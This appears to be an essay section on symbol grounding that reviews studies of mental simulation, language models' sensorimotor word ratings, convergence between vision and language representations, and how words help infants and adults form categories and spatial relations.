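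In Brain Inspired's *BI 164 Gary Lupyan* (2023), Lupyan asks how much grounding a system would need to have meaning. He finds it strange to suppose that a system with no grounding has no meaning, while a little grounding suddenly makes everything meaningful. Harnad can partly answer the question with the example of a dictionary, because someone who already knows enough of its words can learn the rest from definitions. But that makes grounding a matter of degree. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes to settle the question by looking for measurable differences between the concepts of grounded and ungrounded systems.

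### Do people picture the nail?

According to *Revisiting Mental Simulation in Language Comprehension*, Barsalou answered Harnad's problem by proposing that people understand language by reactivating traces of earlier experiences. In 2001, Robert Stanfield and Rolf Zwaan tested this with sentences much like George's. People read about a nail going into a wall or a floor, then saw a picture of a nail and decided whether the sentence had mentioned that object. They were faster when the pictured nail pointed the way the sentence implied.

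A much larger test, with nearly 4,000 people, did not support that result. *Investigating object orientation effects across 18 languages* (2025) reports no compelling evidence of an advantage for the matching orientation. The evidence for colour is better. In *Automatic mental simulation in native and non-native speakers*, van Zuijlen, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that people were faster and more accurate when a pictured object had the colour the sentence implied. Readers may therefore picture some features automatically but not others, and orientation, the feature George chose, is one of the doubtful ones.

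George could reply that these experiments test what readers do automatically, whereas he asked a direct question. He also accepted that people often get by with quick associations. But even a direct question about the nail doesn't require a picture. A reader can infer that the nail is vertical because ceilings are horizontal and people usually drive nails straight in. Lupyan points out that people with little or no visual imagery manage many tasks that seem to need it, because they can do them in other ways.

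### Comparing the concepts of people and language models

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared four language models' ratings of about 4,442 words with existing ratings from thousands of people. This kind of comparison could measure the effect of grounding. Of the 18 features rated, seven had no direct connection with a sense or a movement, such as how pleasant or exciting something is. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concerned actions with different parts of the body.

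For each feature, the researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. The table counts the features for which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Model | Trained on | Other features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
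| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

This is roughly what George would have predicted. GPT-4 also improved most over GPT-3.5 on features that people associate with sight, which suggests that images supplied something the text lacked. But images can't explain all of the improvement. For taste, GPT-3.5 fell short of human agreement by 2.79 standard deviations and GPT-4 by only 0.05, although a photograph doesn't show how food tastes. Gemini had also learned from images, but it matched people on none of the sensory or movement features.

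A later experiment suggests that some of the missing information was in the text. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572. The similarity between the model's arrangement of the words and people's rose from 0.192 to 0.724, where 1 is a perfect match. Training on Dutch ratings raised the score for English words to 0.577. The training added ratings but no sensory experience, so the model must already have learned a good deal about the test words that it wasn't using in its ratings. But training on the same subject in a question-and-answer format helped much less, so the model may have learned how to rate words rather than gained a better understanding of them.

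Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, ask how much sensory experience language already contains. If it contains a lot, a model trained only on text gets sensory information second-hand. Ratings are also a limited measure of a concept, because a model can correctly report that people experience cups mainly with their hands and still lack any concept of how to pick one up.

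### Do pictures and text lead to the same representations?

Another way to find out what text contains is to compare a network that has only seen pictures with one that has only read text. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that such networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared embeddings of Wikipedia pictures with embeddings of the captions. For each picture they found the ten most similar pictures, and for its caption the ten most similar captions. The score is the share of these neighbours that belong to the same items:

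*s* = |*N*(picture) ∩ *N*(caption)| / 10

The score *s* is 0.3 if three of the ten pictures nearest to a photograph of a red cup have captions that are also among the ten nearest to the photograph's caption. Better language models tended to have higher average scores, but the highest was only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong or weak agreement.

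They also gave a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Some networks learn embeddings whose similarity reflects how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) ≈ log [P(*a* | *b*) / P(*a*)] + constant

Suppose cups appear in 10% of all scenes but in 40% of scenes with a saucer, a ratio of 4. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, the ratio would be the same for pictures and words, so both networks would learn the same similarities. Something like this happens with colours. Networks that learn which colours occur together in images, or which colour words occur together in text, arrange the colours roughly as people perceive them. Text therefore contains information about how colours look, even if nobody set out to record it.

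But real descriptions and pictures don't correspond one to one. "A cup on a tray" fits countless photographs, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no photograph conveys a belief in the freedom of speech. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by increasing the number of items from 1,024 to 15 million. With more items, a vision network may match a photograph of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make of car. The score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

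The representations in vision and language networks still matched on broad categories. More detailed captions improved the match, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Koepke and colleagues conclude that both kinds of network represent fine details but organise them differently. This is a problem for the idea of one shared representation, but it doesn't show that the details are missing from the text.

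Other critics have questioned the measurements. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger networks can score higher by chance. They shuffled the pairs of pictures and captions to measure how well unrelated items match, then corrected the scores for this chance agreement. After the correction, agreement about the overall arrangement largely disappeared, but agreement about near neighbours remained. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, reply that the overall agreement survives when comparing which items are related instead of the exact distances between them.

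Even perfect agreement wouldn't show what the networks represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations can't distinguish between some possible meanings of a representation. For example, if cows in the data always stand on grass, an embedding that seems to represent cows might represent grassy fields instead. It suggests studying how networks use their representations in tasks.

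In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), researchers took the internal direction that makes a text-only model more likely to produce a certain word and converted it for use in a vision-language model, using a rotation fitted on a subset of words. When they added the converted direction to one region of an image, the vision-language model reported a different object there. This is better evidence of a shared concept than a correlation, because the second model used what the first had learned. But the second model had also learned from text, so the experiment doesn't show that a network without language could have used the same direction.

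### What remains of George's claim

George was wrong to suggest that text contains so little of the relevant information. Models trained on it can recover how colours are arranged, which broad categories things belong to and much of how people feel about them. His claim holds up better for movement, where the language models matched people least well. People who write about cups can also assume that their readers have held one, so they leave out what a robot needs to know.

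George's prediction about scaling is harder to judge. He said in 2020 that a truly intelligent system would do experiments and revise its hypotheses, and GPT-6 Astra did something like this in the ARC-AGI-3 games. But the leading models now learn from images as well as text, so their success doesn't show what models could have achieved with text alone.

The claim that understanding language requires grounded concepts fits children well, since they understand something about containers and support before they can talk. It is less convincing for machines. If a model trained only on text could answer any question about Sally and the nail, someone could still deny that it understood, but only by making grounding part of the definition of understanding. Harnad would accept that definition, because he thinks a word has meaning for someone only if they can connect it with what it refers to. But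 the model would still depend on the experience of the people who wrote its training text, so it wouldn't show that language can begin without grounded concepts.

### Names and categories

Language may also help to form the concepts it expresses. Sandra Waxman describes words as invitations to form categories. In 2010, Alissa Ferry, Susan Hespos and Waxman showed 46 infants aged three and four months a series of pictures from one category, such as dinosaurs. Some infants heard a phrase that named each one with the same made-up word, and others heard tones. All the infants then saw a new dinosaur and an animal of another kind, such as a fish. Only those who had heard the phrases looked at the two differently, which suggests that they had formed a category.

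However, Ferry, Hespos and Waxman reported in 2013 that lemur calls helped infants form categories as much as speech did at three and four months, but no longer helped at six months. Speech played backwards didn't help. Very young infants therefore seem to respond to a certain kind of sound, and the effect seems to become specific to human speech only later. Christopher Robinson and Vladimir Sloutsky found in 2007 that names gave infants of 8 and 12 months no advantage over silence. They suggested that unfamiliar sounds distract infants from what they are looking at, and that words distract them less than other sounds do. This would explain why infants do better with words than with tones, even if naming itself doesn't help. Infants can also form some categories in silence, as the experiments with cats and dogs showed.

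The evidence for adults is clearer because the comparison included a group that received no names. In a 2007 experiment by Lupyan, David Rakison and James McClelland, people learned which of two kinds of alien to approach and which to avoid. After each choice they found out whether they were right, and some also received a made-up name for that kind of alien. The name added no information, but people who received it learned faster. Learning where each kind of alien lived didn't have the same effect. Lupyan thinks a name draws attention to the features that matter for a task, while people usually still remember the other details.

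Names can also affect what adults see. In 2013, Lupyan and Emily Ward showed a picture to one eye and flashing patterns to the other, which can keep the picture out of awareness. People were better at detecting a hidden pumpkin if they had just heard the word "pumpkin", and worse if they had heard the name of something else. But these adults already knew what pumpkins were, so the experiment shows that words can activate a concept, not that they create it.

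### Words for relations

Dedre Gentner has argued that words are especially useful for learning relations, which are harder to notice than objects. In experiments she ran with Mary Jo Rattermann, a child and an experimenter each had three objects of different sizes. The experimenter hid a sticker under an object in the experimenter's set, and the child had to look under the object with the same size rank in the child's set, such as the middle one. This was hard because the same object sometimes had a different rank in each set, so a child who matched objects instead of ranks would choose wrongly.

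Without special words, three-year-olds chose correctly 54% of the time with plain objects and 32% with more distinctive ones, where guessing would give 33%. When the experimenter called the objects "Daddy", "Mommy" and "Baby", the children scored 89% and 79%. This is a large effect, but the words probably worked by reminding the children of a pattern of sizes they already knew from families. The words helped them apply a relation in a new place, which the kitchen task also requires.

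Infants can learn some relations without a word for them. In 2015, Ferry, Hespos and Gentner showed infants of seven and nine months pairs of objects that were either the same or different. After four examples, the 64 infants could recognise the relation in new pairs. In another of their experiments, infants who saw only one example did not. Comparing examples can therefore partly substitute for a name, and a second pair of photographs might similarly help a wordless agent.

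Deaf children who have had no access to a language provide a more direct test. Gentner, Aslı Özyürek and colleagues studied such children in Istanbul and found that the gestures the children had made up to communicate didn't express spatial relations. In 2013 the researchers reported that another group of these children did worse on a spatial matching task than hearing children who had done equally well on a different cognitive test. This suggests that language helps children learn to use spatial relations, although children without a language also miss much of the teaching and conversation that other children get.

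### The blue wall

Elizabeth Spelke proposed that language lets people combine the separate systems of core knowledge they are born with. The best-known evidence comes from experiments she did with Linda Hermer in the 1990s. A toddler watched someone hide a toy in the corner of a small rectangular room, then turned around with their eyes covered until they no longer knew which way they were facing. The shape of the room narrows the search to two diagonally opposite corners, for example those with a long wall on the left. If one wall is blue, its colour distinguishes the two corners. Adults used the blue wall, but toddlers searched both corners about equally often.

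Spelke suggested that the toddlers could represent the shape of the room and the colour of the wall but couldn't combine them, and that a phrase such as "left of the blue wall" would let them do so. In support of this, adults who repeated a recorded passage aloud during the task also ignored the blue wall, but adults who clapped out a rhythm did not.

Later experiments showed that language isn't necessary. Amy Learmonth, Lynn Nadel and Nora Newcombe found in 2002 that young children did use the coloured wall in a room twice as long and twice as wide. Other researchers found that fish and monkeys can combine the shape of a space with a coloured landmark. In 2008, Kristin Ratliff and Newcombe reported that adults could use the wall while repeating speech if the researchers explained the task more fully beforehand. Confusion about the task may therefore explain part of the effect of repeating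 speech.

Language may still make the combination more reliable. In 2010, Jennie Pyers, Spelke and colleagues compared two generations of deaf adults in Nicaragua who had learned a new sign language at different stages of its development. The younger generation had more consistent signs for left and right and did better at finding hidden objects after being turned around. Both generations had learned to sign at the same age, so the difference probably came from the language itself, though their schooling may also have differed.

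### Having, acquiring and sharing concepts

People who say that thought depends on language may mean that nobody can have a concept without language, that some concepts can be acquired only with language, or that language lets people share concepts they already have. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Davidson's argument supports the first claim, but little else does. Premack's chimpanzees are evidence against it, as are the adults with severe aphasia who could still reason about causes. The aphasia studies leave the second claim open, however.

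The psychologist Lev Vygotsky held a version of the second claim. According to *Conceptual development from the perspective of a brain-inspired robotic architecture* (Giorgi, Golosio and colleagues, 2023), he thought that children develop concepts with the help of adults, and that some, such as scientific concepts, depend on entirely linguistic forms of reasoning. Giorgi and colleagues illustrate the difference with "dog" and "germ". An infant can form a category of dogs by meeting several, but a child usually hears about germs before connecting the word with experience. Exact numbers above three are another likely example, given the deaf adults in Nicaragua who couldn't reliably match larger sets.

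For ordinary concepts such as "in" or "same", the evidence supports a weaker view than Vygotsky's. Words make these concepts easier to learn or apply, but infants can acquire at least simple forms of them without words. Giorgi and colleagues go further and call language an essential part of conceptual development. Their robot changed how it grouped things in response to spoken instructions. But a person had taught it through language from the start, so their work doesn't show what a robot would learn without language.

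Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson come closest to the third claim, since they argue that language is mainly a tool for communication. Nobody disputes that people use language to share concepts, but the stronger idea that language does nothing else is hard to reconcile with Lupyan's alien experiment, in which people who already had all the information they needed still learned faster when given a name.

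An agent could learn "red cup" by looking and "on the tray" by moving cups around. But if the cups were being moved because they had germs on them, somebody would probably have to tell the agent that.
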